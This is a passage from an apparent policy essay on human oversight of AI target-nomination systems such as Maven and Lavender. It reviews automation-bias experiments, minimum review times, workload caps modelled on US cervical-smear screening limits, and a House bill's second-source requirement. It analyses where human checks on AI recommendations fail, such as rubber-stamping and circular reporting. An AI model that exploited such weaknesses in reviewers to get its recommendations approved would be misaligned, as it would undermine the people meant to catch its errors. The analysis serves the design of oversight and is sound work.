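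Forcing everyone to take longer may not produce the same caution. A person who has noticed something odd in a file will spend longer on it, so the doubt may have caused the delay. A reviewer who is satisfied with the file may not develop any doubt when made to spend the same time on it. In the experiment, participants facing higher stakes also took longer and still tended to defer more to wrong advice, although that difference was not statistically significant.

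Even when researchers control the time, giving people more of it does not always make them less likely to defer to the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine providers, describes earlier work in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first answer and accept the AI's. This could have been an improvement if the AI was usually right, but the rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether people corrected a mistake or talked themselves into the AI's answer.

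When the delay occurs also matters. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) cites research by Efendić and colleagues which found that people judge an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate, and rely on them less, when the algorithm takes a long time to produce them, apparently because they assume prediction should be easy for a computer. A pause before a nomination appears might therefore make reviewers more sceptical, but for a reason unrelated to the target, so they would probably approve fewer good nominations as well as fewer bad ones.

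### When the time does not help

The experiments closest in subject to the use of force show that unlimited time can achieve little. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports on a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants could take as long as they wanted to say which symbol it had carried.

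A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online, before choosing whether to fire a missile. Online, their accuracy fell from 65 percent before the robot spoke to 41 percent after it disagreed, which is worse than chance. Participants changed their answers even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

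Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. They also never compared short deliberation with long, so their results can't show that time made no difference. But the task did reproduce one feature of bad target review, because the symbol, which was the decisive evidence, had disappeared and looking at the picture for longer could not recover it. A reviewer whose screen shows a name and a score without the intelligence behind them has the same problem.

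A reviewer who has the evidence may still not look at it. Hua and colleagues cite research in which people searched medical X-rays less thoroughly when they had an automated aid and little time. A mandatory wait would remove the time pressure but not the aid, so reviewers might still search less thoroughly than they would without it.

The reviewer may also spend the extra time building a case for the machine's answer. Rastogi and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations supporting an AI's decision tended to worsen over-reliance. If the file opens with a page of reasons for striking the warehouse, a two-minute minimum may do little more than ensure that the reviewer reads them. The pathologists' results also give reason for caution, because their average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when they had the AI's help, and they relied on it more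 in the cases where they felt surer. None of these experiments isolated rationalisation during a compulsory delay, so the risk is plausible but its size has not been measured.

### Answering before the machine does

One remedy is to make reviewers think before they see the recommendation. Researchers call design features that do this cognitive forcing functions. Holbrook and colleagues give two examples, which are requiring a period of deliberation before the AI's advice appears and showing the advice only if the person asks for it. Rastogi and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Park and colleagues made people deliberate for longer before they saw an AI's prediction.

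*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, tested forcing functions on people planning healthy meals with an AI's help. The forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with only showing the AI's explanations, but people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. People also tended to perform worse with the designs they liked and trusted more, so an army that chose a review screen by asking its analysts which they preferred might well pick one that led to more mistakes.

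The study *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested showing people the AI's advice only when it contradicted their own answer. Participants followed the advice less under this arrangement, which is an advantage only when their own judgment is good. They kept a correct answer in 84 percent of cases when the advice was wrong, but also kept a wrong answer in 41 percent of cases when the advice was correct. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the ways of presenting advice.

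Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation would also be somewhat slower. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* found that, under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation at the start answered faster than those who saw it later, with about the same accuracy.

Withholding the software's judgment until reviewers have formed their own is harder with targets than with faces. An analyst could easily classify the vehicles outside the warehouse before seeing the software's label. But a reviewer who opens a nomination already knows that the software has identified a possible target. Hiding that would require mixing in files that the software had not nominated, such as those on known civilian warehouses, so that reviewers could not assume every file was a nomination. Reviewers would then have more files to read.

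### Cadets, the public and experienced specialists

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants then heard from a supposed human analyst or AI, which might be wrong, and could change their answers. They switched about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which cut the time from ten seconds to seven but also hid more of the aircraft. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase came from having less time. Military training may reduce people's tendency to accept machine errors.

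*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants had enough information to check the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

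This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in AI and decision-making may explain it, although they can't prove that. Familiarity with AI may also have played a part, since it grew considerably between 2022, when the public answered, and 2025, when the cadets did. A 22-year-old taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit is also in a different situation from an officer at the end of a night shift.

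Experts can miss machine errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues did not vary the time allowed, so a delay might have helped, but the radiologists made these errors while looking at the actual evidence in their own speciality.

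People's own accounts of how much they rely on a machine are a poor substitute for such measurements. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, no participant who had a robot adviser described following it blindly. One called the system "useful for intel" but added, "I do not particularly trust it for advice". A target nomination is presented as intelligence, so this scepticism might not apply to it.

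More human scrutiny could arguably make matters worse. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study were 79 percent accurate with the machine's help, while the machine alone would have been 92 percent accurate. They overruled it too often when it was right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

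This objection is strong where the machine is better than the person and the task is only recognition. It is weaker for the warehouse, where a correct label answers only part of the question, and for software that recognises targets less well than analysts do, as Maven did in its early tests.

### What delay the evidence supports

Ten seconds was the generous condition in the face-matching experiment but the rushed one in the pathology experiment, so there is little reason to set a single minimum for every kind of review. For a simple visual check, such as confirming that the yellow box contains a truck, ten seconds is about the shortest period with any experimental support, and that support is thin. Giving people five seconds instead of two did not measurably reduce their reliance on the machine.

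No experiment described here supports a particular minimum review time for a full target file. The right minimum is probably in minutes, because a person can't read the intelligence, study the imagery and consider the neighbours in less, but that estimate is based only on how long the task takes. An armed service could set a better-supported minimum by planting errors in old files, giving the files to skilled reviewers and measuring when more time stops improving their results.

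The research offers more guidance on what kind of delay to require. The best-supported kind has reviewers examine the underlying evidence and record a judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. Where that is impractical, the minimum review time should at least count only while the evidence is open. Rules could reasonably add time for low-confidence nominations, as long as high-confidence ones still get a proper minimum. Locking the approval button for a set period has the least support, because it guarantees none of the conditions under which time seemed to help.

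### A test with targeting staff

A useful experiment would randomly assign people who review targets to one of four groups and give them all realistic files. The first group would have no minimum review time. The second would wait two minutes with the approve button locked and the file closed. The third would wait the same two minutes with the evidence open, and the fourth would also have to record their own view before seeing the recommendation. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of waiting from the effects of examining the evidence and of recording a view first.

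The main result should be the share of wrong nominations that reviewers approve. Reporting wrong approvals as a share of all files can make a bad result look harmless. If 10 in every 100 nominations are wrong, roughly what Abraham's sources believed about Lavender, reviewers who wrongly approve four files in 100 approve 40 percent of the machine's errors. The researchers would also have to count the correct nominations that reviewers reject, and record which documents reviewers open and for how long.

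Such a test would have to be large. Suppose reviewers approve 40 percent of wrong nominations without a minimum review time and 30 percent with one. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards takes roughly 350 wrong nominations in each group, and more if each person reviews many files. If 10 percent of nominations are wrong, each group needs about 3,500 nominations in total. Raising the error rate would reduce that number, but it could also make reviewers unusually suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people miss more machine errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

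The planted errors should differ in how a reviewer could find them. A civilian lorry labelled as military is visible in the imagery. A reviewer might need a more recent document to learn that a military site has since become a school. Some errors should leave no trace in the file. Extra time can't help reviewers detect those, so if reviewers with a minimum review time still reject more of them, the delay has made them more reluctant to approve targets without making them better at checking.

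## Caps on the number of targets per reviewer

A workload cap limits the total number of nominations a reviewer decides, while a minimum review time only protects each decision separately. A reviewer who must spend two minutes on every file could follow that rule for fourteen hours and decide 420 nominations, and would probably read the last file much less carefully than the first.

A cap does not guarantee that any particular target gets a careful review, because the reviewer chooses how to divide the time. Under a limit of 30 an hour, a reviewer could decide on 29 nominations in five minutes and spend the rest of the hour on the thirtieth. That might be good judgment if the 29 were familiar missile sites and the thirtieth was an apartment block, but the reviewer might also have approved the 29 carelessly. A cap therefore probably works best alongside a modest minimum review time for each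 target.

### Choosing the period and the unit

An hourly cap prevents bursts of sign-offs. If Bloomberg's figures for Maven are right, a cap of 30 an hour would bring reviewers back from 80 to their earlier pace, but the same person could continue at that pace all night. A cap per shift does more to limit fatigue, though a reviewer could use up the allowance in the first hour, or finish one shift and start another with a neighbouring unit. A daily cap that follows the person between units would prevent reviewers from getting a new allowance by switching units, and drafters could add an hourly cap to prevent rushing.

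Drafters would also have to decide whether a cap counts only approvals or every decision. If only approvals count, a reviewer can read and reject hundreds of files and grow just as tired. Counting every decision matches the work better, but it gives commanders a reason to resent rejections, because each one uses up part of the cap. If a commander wants 50 strikes from a reviewer with 55 decisions left, the sixth rejection puts that number out of reach.

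A cap on a whole unit limits the pace of the campaign however many people the unit employs, so a military would find it harder to accept than a cap on each reviewer. It also does little to limit any one reviewer's workload, since one officer in a unit of twenty could approve all 400 targets allowed in a day. A better version would multiply a personal cap by the number of qualified reviewers on duty, so that the unit could raise its output only by adding reviewers.

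No armed force or legislature appears to have publicly proposed a numerical cap on nominations per reviewer. One may exist in classified orders or in a little-noticed bill, but for now the idea is best treated as a suggestion. According to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), Senator Gillibrand's bill would require designated human decision-makers with documented authority and a practical ability to override the system. The article mentions no limit on how many decisions each could make. It cites an Economist report that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000, a rate "beyond human scope", and predicts that either the safeguards or the ambition will have to give way. A cap would make much of that conflict a matter of how many reviewers a force can supply.

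### How many reviewers a campaign would need

The number of reviewers follows from a simple formula:

reviewers needed = (targets × review time × reviews per target) ÷ working time per reviewer

Working time here means the hours each person actually spends reviewing over the whole period. The American total in the sworn declaration about Iran was roughly 2,000 targets in four days. If each target needs 30 minutes, reviewing 2,000 would take 1,000 hours. If a reviewer can manage six effective hours a day, each supplies 24 hours of working time over the four days, so the command would need 42 reviewers, or 84 if two people must review each target. At 20 seconds per target, one person could review all 2,000 in about 11 hours and finish on the second day.

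The 30 minutes and the six hours are both illustrative guesses. Together they imply a cap of 12 targets a day for each reviewer, which would rise to 24 if the minimum were 15 minutes per target.

A command may also need more reviewers than these averages indicate. If half of the 2,000 targets arrive on the first day, it needs 84 reviewers that day, even if each target is reviewed only once. The formula also counts nominations, not approved targets, and reviewers who do their job will reject some nominations. If they reject one in five, a command that wants 2,000 approved targets has to review 2,500 nominations, which takes 53 reviewers instead of 42.

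Even so, the staffing requirement looks manageable. Forty-two reviewers is about twice the size of the Army's 20-person Maven cell and a tiny fraction of the Iraq war cell, which had more than 2,000 people. With shifts spread around the clock, only ten or eleven would be reviewing at any moment. At the 5,000 targets a day that Manson reports, the formula gives 417 reviewers, which is a serious commitment but still far fewer people than the Iraq war cell had.

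A cap causes more problems at senior levels, where the command can't simply add people. A general who personally approved all 2,000 targets, working the same six hours a day, would have 43 seconds for each. A cap on that general's decisions would force the command either to strike fewer targets or to delegate approval to more officers. Delegation creates other problems if the junior officers have less authority to refuse.

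### The American limit on cervical smears

The closest tested precedent comes from medical laboratories. In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a technologist searches a slide of cells for signs of cancer or of changes that could lead to it. Most slides are normal, so most of these long searches find nothing.

Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the daily limit on slides per screener to a Wall Street Journal report of November 1987 on "Pap mills" that gave their screeners an incentive to rush. Ann Moriarty, a cytopathologist who chaired the relevant committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that some laboratories had paid technologists by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which led to a maximum of 100. Moriarty said that officials chose the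 numbers "without any scientific backing".

The current US federal rule (42 CFR 493.1274) bars anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and a person who examines 100 must spread them over at least eight hours. The limit applies to a technologist's total across all laboratories. Laboratories must record the slides and the hours, and they must not use 100 as a performance target.

Below that ceiling, a supervisor must set a personal limit for each technologist based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months. To measure performance, the supervisor has someone re-examine at least a tenth of the slides the technologist called normal, and compares their own findings with the technologist's on slides the technologist called abnormal.

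A person who screens for fewer than eight hours gets a proportionate allowance, so four hours permits 50 slides. The daily cap therefore also limits average speed, to one slide every 4.8 minutes. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories for the College, noted that a laboratory with one slide a year could break the rule by screening it in four minutes. A military cap could be prorated in the same way. If the cap were twelve nominations over six hours, a reviewer who worked for one hour could review only two, and so could not use up the day's allowance in that hour.

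### Counting what the machine has already screened

The rule became harder to apply once software began to help with screening. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which American regulators approved in 2003, scans each slide and picks out 22 fields for the technologist to examine. The technologist can report the slide as negative if all 22 look normal, but must otherwise examine the whole slide. Regulators allowed 200 slides a day on this system because they reasoned that examining part of a slide takes less time.

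The evidence for 200 slides a day was poor. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) explains that the manufacturer's trial extrapolated its fastest daily rates from shorter periods. One technologist's average of 230 slides a day came from only four and a half hours of daily screening. The top figure, 320, was one technologist's best hourly rate multiplied by eight. No one in the trial had examined that many slides in a day. A planner could easily make the same mistake by multiplying a figure such as 80 sign-offs an hour by the length of a shift.

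Inspectors then disagreed about how to count a slide that the technologist had examined both ways. In 2010 regulators settled on a formula, which Gagnon (2012) set out for the federal advisory committee on laboratories:

1.5 × (slides examined both ways) + 0.5 × (machine-selected fields only) + 1 × (whole slide only) ≤ 100

The FDA, which regulates these devices, warned at the time that exceeding the maximum jeopardised cancer detection and endangered public health. Personal limits still apply with newer software. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the instructions for an AI system that examines whole-slide images, calls for supervisors to set a limit for each user.

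The formula measures effort reasonably well, but it gives technologists an incentive not to examine slides fully. A slide passed after a quick look uses half a unit, while one examined properly uses three times as much. Bredt saw some merit in the complaint that this penalises people for finding abnormalities. Under a similar formula, a target reviewer who asked for another drone pass over a warehouse would use up more of the day's allowance. It would be safer to fix the weights in advance by type of target, so that an apartment block always counted for more than an isolated radar and taking a second look used no extra allowance.

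### What heavier workloads did to accuracy

Elsheikh and colleagues followed three technologists at an Indianapolis laboratory for eight weeks while they used the imaging system. The technologists worked at their usual speed for three weeks and as fast as they felt was safe for the next three. In the last two weeks, they tried to work about 15 percent faster still. Colleagues rescreened all 9,667 smears.

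Their output rose from an average of 88 slides a day to 118, and the average time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. They examined the whole slide in 20.1 percent of cases, down from 25.2. The share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4 to 8.3 percent. The number of missed cases that their colleagues caught rose from 11 to 21, or from 3.8 to 7.0 percent of the abnormal findings, but the increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.08).

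The published figures don't fully agree. The technologists' separate counts for the last two weeks add up to 8.6 percent abnormal, while the paper's combined count gives 9.7 percent. All three technologists found a smaller share of abnormal slides at the end than at the start, so the decline may well be real, but results from three people in one laboratory can't establish its size.

The interviews afterwards are more useful for designing a cap. The technologists had stopped glancing outside the machine's 22 fields and had begun to treat subtle changes as normal. They had also stopped showing difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long. They felt guilty about the patients, and sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

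All of these shortcuts led towards the answer that let them move on, which in a laboratory is "normal". In target review, that answer depends on the software. If approving a target takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation, tired reviewers will probably approve too many targets.

The study also gives some support to CSIS's more optimistic view of Maven. In the first three weeks, the laboratory relieved the technologists of clerical checks that normally took about a minute per slide. All three said that this raised their output without changing how they screened, and that they could comfortably continue. Removing the clerical work did no apparent harm, but problems began when the laboratory also asked them to work faster.

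In a review for the College's magazine, Elsheikh (2015) describes a similar experiment by Levi and colleagues, with three technologists and a different imaging system, in which missed cases also rose when the technologists screened more than 100 slides a day. He also describes a review by Renshaw and colleagues, who compared machine-assisted with manual screening across the published studies. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. From 60 to 103, technologists with the imaging system found more serious abnormalities. Above 103, that benefit disappeared. Elsheikh took part in most of this research. He calls all the results of both experiments statistically significant, which is a stronger claim than his 2010 paper supports for missed cases.

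### Why professional bodies advised a lower number

In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using these systems average no more than 70 slides a day under the official formula. Several other professional societies endorsed the recommendation. Elsheikh, explaining the advice, argued that the approved limits ignored fatigue, breaks and time spent at the computer. Roberson (2012), commenting for the technologists' society, noted that the ceiling of 100 predated automated screening.

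The recommended limit of 70 units can allow 100 slides. A technologist who looks only at the machine's fields on 80 slides and examines another 20 in full uses 40 units on the first group and 30 on the second. The society's other recommendations addressed the shortcuts more directly. Technologists should screen for no more than seven hours a day and take breaks that are not spent on data entry. They should also examine the whole slide in at least 15 percent of cases, or at twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher.

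A target reviewer could have a similar quota for deeper checks, such as opening the raw intelligence on a fixed share of nominations. This would catch reviewers who work steadily and stay within the cap but look at almost nothing. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a consultant's comment to the same advisory committee, Gill (2012) says that almost any lower limit would have been an improvement but that "adjusting numbers alone is insufficient".

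Daily limits on slides vary widely between countries. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists 32 in the UK, 25 to 50 in Italy, 70 in Australia and 80 in Canada. Laboratories may expect different work from each technologist, but a threefold gap between the UK and the United States suggests that research alone did not determine these limits. A military setting a cap on targets per reviewer would have even less evidence to use.

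### Whether the ceiling became a quota

Some laboratories may have treated the maximum as a goal despite the ban on doing so. Moriarty warned of this and had heard rumours of owners who expected 200 machine-assisted slides before anyone could go home, though she knew of no one who did it. Elsheikh reported that some laboratories set "productivity expectations" for individuals, which usually escaped the ban because they were not fixed minimums.

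In his experiment, the managers explicitly told the three technologists that the final figure was not a quota, but the technologists treated it as one, and two used a timer to keep pace. An officer who hears that the cell is expected to clear 300 nominations tonight would probably also treat that number as a quota, whatever the regulations call it.

The federal maximum had not become the normal pace in New York laboratories. Birdsong (2012), commenting for the American Society for Clinical Pathology, cited a survey in which 59 of 67 laboratories there reported no more than about 69 slides a day, and only three exceeded 90. But Bredt estimated that laboratories set the personal limit at the federal maximum for 95 to 99 percent of technologists, although the rule requires supervisors to judge each person separately. He had also never seen a laboratory catch its own staff exceeding the limits.

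More recent software has raised output again. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, studied a Dallas laboratory before and after it adopted Hologic's AI system. The number of cases stayed about the same, but the average number of technologists on duty each day fell from 10.4 to 8.1, and cases per technologist rose from 74.5 to 94.7 a day. One technologist went from 61 to 122.5 cases a day, which was presumably legal because of the counting rules for machine-assisted slides.

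Weatherhead and colleagues, one of whom works for Hologic, conclude that diagnostic performance did not suffer. The share of abnormal results rose slightly, whereas in Indianapolis it fell, and the rise counts in the system's favour. But a change in the mix of results doesn't show how many abnormal slides people missed. The laboratory also used the time saved to work with fewer people. A targeting cell that saves time with Maven can do the same unless a cap prevents it.

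Caps can also loosen over time. New York limits technologists to 80 cervical slides a day, though a laboratory director can approve up to 96 for someone with a good record. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), a set of revisions proposed in August, appears to raise the general limit to 100 and abolish the individual exception. If so, any technologist could read 96 slides a day without first showing a record of accuracy, unless a supervisor set a lower limit.

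Moriarty thinks the American cap worked, and credits it as one of the main reasons that the quality of screening has improved since 1988. This is informed opinion, since Congress brought in rescreening and other checks in the same period and no one ran a comparison group without the cap. At most, we can conclude that very high workloads probably cause missed disease and that a cap can prevent the highest ones. The evidence doesn't show that 100 was the right limit.

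### Limits on continuous viewing

A daily cap may not prevent lapses of attention. People get worse at noticing rare signals during a long, monotonous watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and this could happen to a reviewer well before they reach any plausible daily cap.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport staff who screen cabin or hold baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes continuously, then review none for at least 10 minutes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) amended some of the rules on training and testing screeners but did not change this limit.

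The airport rule limits screening time but not the number of bags, so a faster conveyor belt means more bags in the same 20 minutes. It is still a good model for analysts who confirm yellow boxes in drone imagery, because they also look at one picture after another for something that may not be there. They could spend the ten-minute break on other work, such as reading reports. The rule fits the review of a full target file less well. A 30-minute review would exceed the limit, and interrupting it after 20 minutes might cause the kind of oversight that the break was meant to prevent.

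The limit also reduces review capacity. Six hours of image review in 20-minute spells, with ten minutes between them, takes almost nine hours. Unless reviewers did other useful work during the breaks, a command would need longer shifts or more people than the formula gives.

The regulation's limit applies only during "an uninterrupted flow of images". That is sensible at a quiet airport, where gaps between passengers already provide a rest. A military version would need a way to tell a real pause from a few seconds' delay while the next nomination loads.

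### What changes in war

Some smears and other laboratory samples are much quicker to read than others, and Moriarty complained that the law "dumped everything in one bucket". Review times for targets vary far more. An analyst may need two minutes to confirm that a known missile launcher hasn't moved and a full day to establish who lives above a suspected weapons store. Counting every target equally would push reviewers to choose launchers, or to review the weapons store as quickly as a launcher. Giving each type of target a fixed weight would reduce that pressure.

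Laboratories also have more control over their workload. The Dallas laboratory took about 65 hours to report a normal result even after the new system sped up its reporting, and an overloaded laboratory can hire staff or let slides wait another day. An enemy can produce hundreds of urgent targets in an afternoon. If it knew of a rigid cap, it could use decoys to exhaust the reviewers' allowance.

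This argument is weaker for planned attacks. The attacking side largely decides how many nominations to request before a war's opening strikes and when to begin, much as a laboratory decides how many contracts to accept. If it has 20 reviewers, each capped at 12 targets a day, it knows that 2,000 targets will take more than eight days to review. It can start earlier, add reviewers or strike fewer targets. The enemy's timetable is a better reason for emergency exceptions than for having no cap.

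The personal limit is the hardest part of the laboratory rule to copy, because it depends on knowing how often each person is wrong. Laboratories can compare a smear with a later tissue sample. When a laboratory finds a serious abnormality, it also rechecks the patient's slides from the previous five years that it had read as normal. A strike often destroys the evidence needed for similar checks, and investigators may never be able to enter the site. Without such feedback, commanders would probably give every reviewer the maximum, as most laboratories did with much better data.

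The laboratories also re-examine at least a tenth of the slides that a technologist has called normal, before the results go out. This check doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. A targeting cell could have a second reviewer re-examine a random tenth of approved nominations before the strike and record how often the two reviewers disagree. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error because both reviewers may believe the same bad intelligence, and detecting that would require planted test cases. Even if the first reviewers approved all 2,000 targets in the earlier example, the second reviews would only raise the number of reviewers needed from 42 to 46.

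## Confirming a target from a source independent of the model

Two careful reviewers who rely on the same wrong file will usually make the same mistake. More time and a lighter workload can't help if nothing in the file reveals the error. Independent corroboration is meant to catch such errors. A bill now in Congress contains a rule of roughly this kind, although its wording requires much less independence than news coverage suggested.

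### What H.R. 9729 would require

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729), a U.S. House bill, would cover any use of force by the American armed forces involving an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". It would require the Secretary of Defense to write procedures that identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each such use of force. The procedures would also have to guarantee "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever the armed forces intend to kill with such a system.

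The second-source clause would require a commander or operator using such a system to verify any target of the system with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence", but only for five years after enactment. The clause would also cover nonlethal attacks, such as a strike on an unmanned radar.

The bill exempts American missile defence systems, and other defences designed to stop weapons used against the United States or its forces, from both the human oversight and second-source requirements. It has no waiver, so if a commander couldn't find a second source, no official could give permission to proceed, even against a fleeting target that only one sensor had detected.

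It is unclear whether the clause would apply to Maven. The bill defines an autonomous weapon but not an AI-enabled system. Its section heading refers to AI-enabled "weapons systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Maven is not a weapon and has no targets of its own. The binding text leaves out the word "weapons", which favours reading the clause to cover systems like Maven. A provision that Representative Sara Jacobs added to the House's annual defence bill avoids this problem. According to Just Security, it would extend the Pentagon's autonomy policy to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force.

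The word "exclusively" creates a larger gap. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* described the clause as requiring "a non-AI source", but a report that a language model drafted and an analyst lightly edited would satisfy the text. A satellite photograph would probably also satisfy it, because no AI generated the photograph, even if the model had found the target there. An analyst could then confirm a truck the model had marked by looking at the same photograph again.

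The Pentagon would have to report to Congress within a year on its procedures and on how far they had prevented or delayed the use of force. The report would be the first public evidence of the military drawbacks of such a rule. But the bill doesn't require the Pentagon to say whether the prevented strikes would have been mistakes, so it could count a prevented strike on a school and one on a missile launcher in the same total.

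Representative Don Beyer introduced the bill on 16 July 2026 with Jacobs, Tom Barrett and Valerie Foushee, and the House referred it to the Armed Services Committee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record. Most bills get no further than referral. Axios considered the annual defence bill the most likely route for such limits, but Just Security's account of the House and Senate versions mentions no second-source requirement in either. Barrett had already tried that route with an amendment to stop AI from independently using offensive lethal force. His office's *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (2026) states that the amendment did not qualify for consideration on the House floor.

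### The sponsors' reasons and a military critique

The sponsors said little about why a second source was necessary. In *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a press release from Jacobs's office, Beyer argued that machines can't understand the value of human life or answer for war crimes. Barrett wanted people to stay in control while the military continued to lead in technology. These are reasons to have a human decide, but a human can still rely on one bad source. Jacobs came closer to justifying a second source when she listed "calculations made on faulty data" among the dangers. Sofia Guerra of Win Without War, an advocacy group that supports the bill, mentioned both bad data and "rubber-stamp approvals".

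No one in the press release explained the five-year limit. The sponsors may see the clause as a precaution while the software improves. But better models would not correct old databases, so the need for a second source could easily last longer than five years.

The main published critique is Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, by Eric Wesley, a retired lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company. They call the bill's intent noble but warn that a rigid requirement for real-time approval could increase civilian and American deaths. They concede that the bill doesn't impose this requirement, because "oversight" could happen earlier in the chain of command. They propose that commanders set the area, time limit, class of target and conditions for aborting, with the strictest human review for systems that operate in populated areas or select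 people as targets.

Wesley and Poynton mention the second-source clause but do not argue against it, which is surprising because the clause could obstruct the kind of mission they defend. In their example, a commander authorises an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles within a defined area for one hour. The bill doesn't make clear whether "any target" in the clause means each vehicle or the class of target. If it means each vehicle, somebody would have to check every one against a second source as the system found it. If it means the class, an intelligence report that enemy armour was in the area might be enough.

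Their accuracy argument is also weaker against this clause than against human approval. They cite a retired general who recalled that the Army could consider a tank gunner ready for battle after he correctly identified 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent. Those figures are a good reason not to assume that people recognise tanks better than machines do. But misrecognition is only one source of error, and an algorithm that correctly identifies everything in a photograph can still be wrong about a building that has changed since the photograph was taken.

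### What counts as independent

Suppose the software has nominated a warehouse because military trucks park there every night. A second analyst could open the same file and agree. This second review helps catch slips, such as a mistyped coordinate, and sometimes a poor judgment. But it does little to catch a false statement in the file, and an analyst who knows a colleague's decision may simply go along with it.

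A check that uses a different method from the model's catches more errors than one that repeats it. An analyst could examine the vehicles by eye in the images the model labelled, or measure them with a separate program. Either check might reveal that the model had mistaken delivery lorries for army trucks, but wouldn't help if the images were two years old or showed the wrong building.

Only different underlying data can reliably expose that kind of error, so independent corroboration should mean checking the target against evidence such as a new drone pass, an intercepted radio message or a report from someone who has been inside. This works best if a different analyst assesses the new evidence before seeing the software's recommendation. It can still fail, because decoy trucks could deceive both a satellite and a person walking past.

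Reports can also look independent when they aren't. Suppose an agency intercepts a phone call that mentions deliveries to the warehouse, and the model uses the transcript in its nomination. An analyst elsewhere reads the same transcript and writes a summary describing the warehouse as a militia supply point. The reviewer sees that a human at another agency wrote the summary and counts it as a second source. If the caller was talking about a different warehouse, both the nomination and the summary are wrong. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. H.R. 9729 would probably accept the summary as verification.

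Old databases can cause the same problem more slowly. A planner copies a building's description from the database onto a new map, another analyst cites the map in a target folder, and a model later reads the folder. The building now has four apparently separate records, three of them recent, but nobody has looked at it since the first entry.

To detect this, a reviewer has to trace each report to the original observation and establish who or what made it, and when. That is easy enough with imagery but harder with informants and intercepts, because agencies conceal the origin of a report to protect the source. The reviewer may not be allowed to know whether two reports came from the same person, so someone with wider access would have to confirm that the sources were different.

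### How much a second source adds

The cost of counting a repeated report as a new one is easy to calculate. The share of confirmed targets that are valid is:

valid share = (v × c) / (v × c + (1 − v) × w)

Here v is the share of nominations that are valid, c is the share of valid nominations that the second source confirms, and w is the share of invalid nominations that it confirms.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 nominations are valid, roughly the accuracy that Abraham's sources attributed to Lavender. An independent second source confirms 95 percent of the valid nominations, or 855, and 20 percent of the invalid ones, or 20. Of the 875 confirmed targets, 97.7 percent are valid. Now suppose the second source shares data with the model, and therefore confirms 80 of the 100 invalid nominations along with the same 855 valid ones. Of the 935 confirmed targets, 91.4 percent are valid, only slightly more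 than the 90 percent before confirmation.

Each second source fails to confirm 45 valid targets, which the command then gives up. Using a source with independent data avoids 80 wrong strikes, while using one with shared data avoids only 20. Officers using shared data might reasonably conclude that corroboration isn't worth the trouble.

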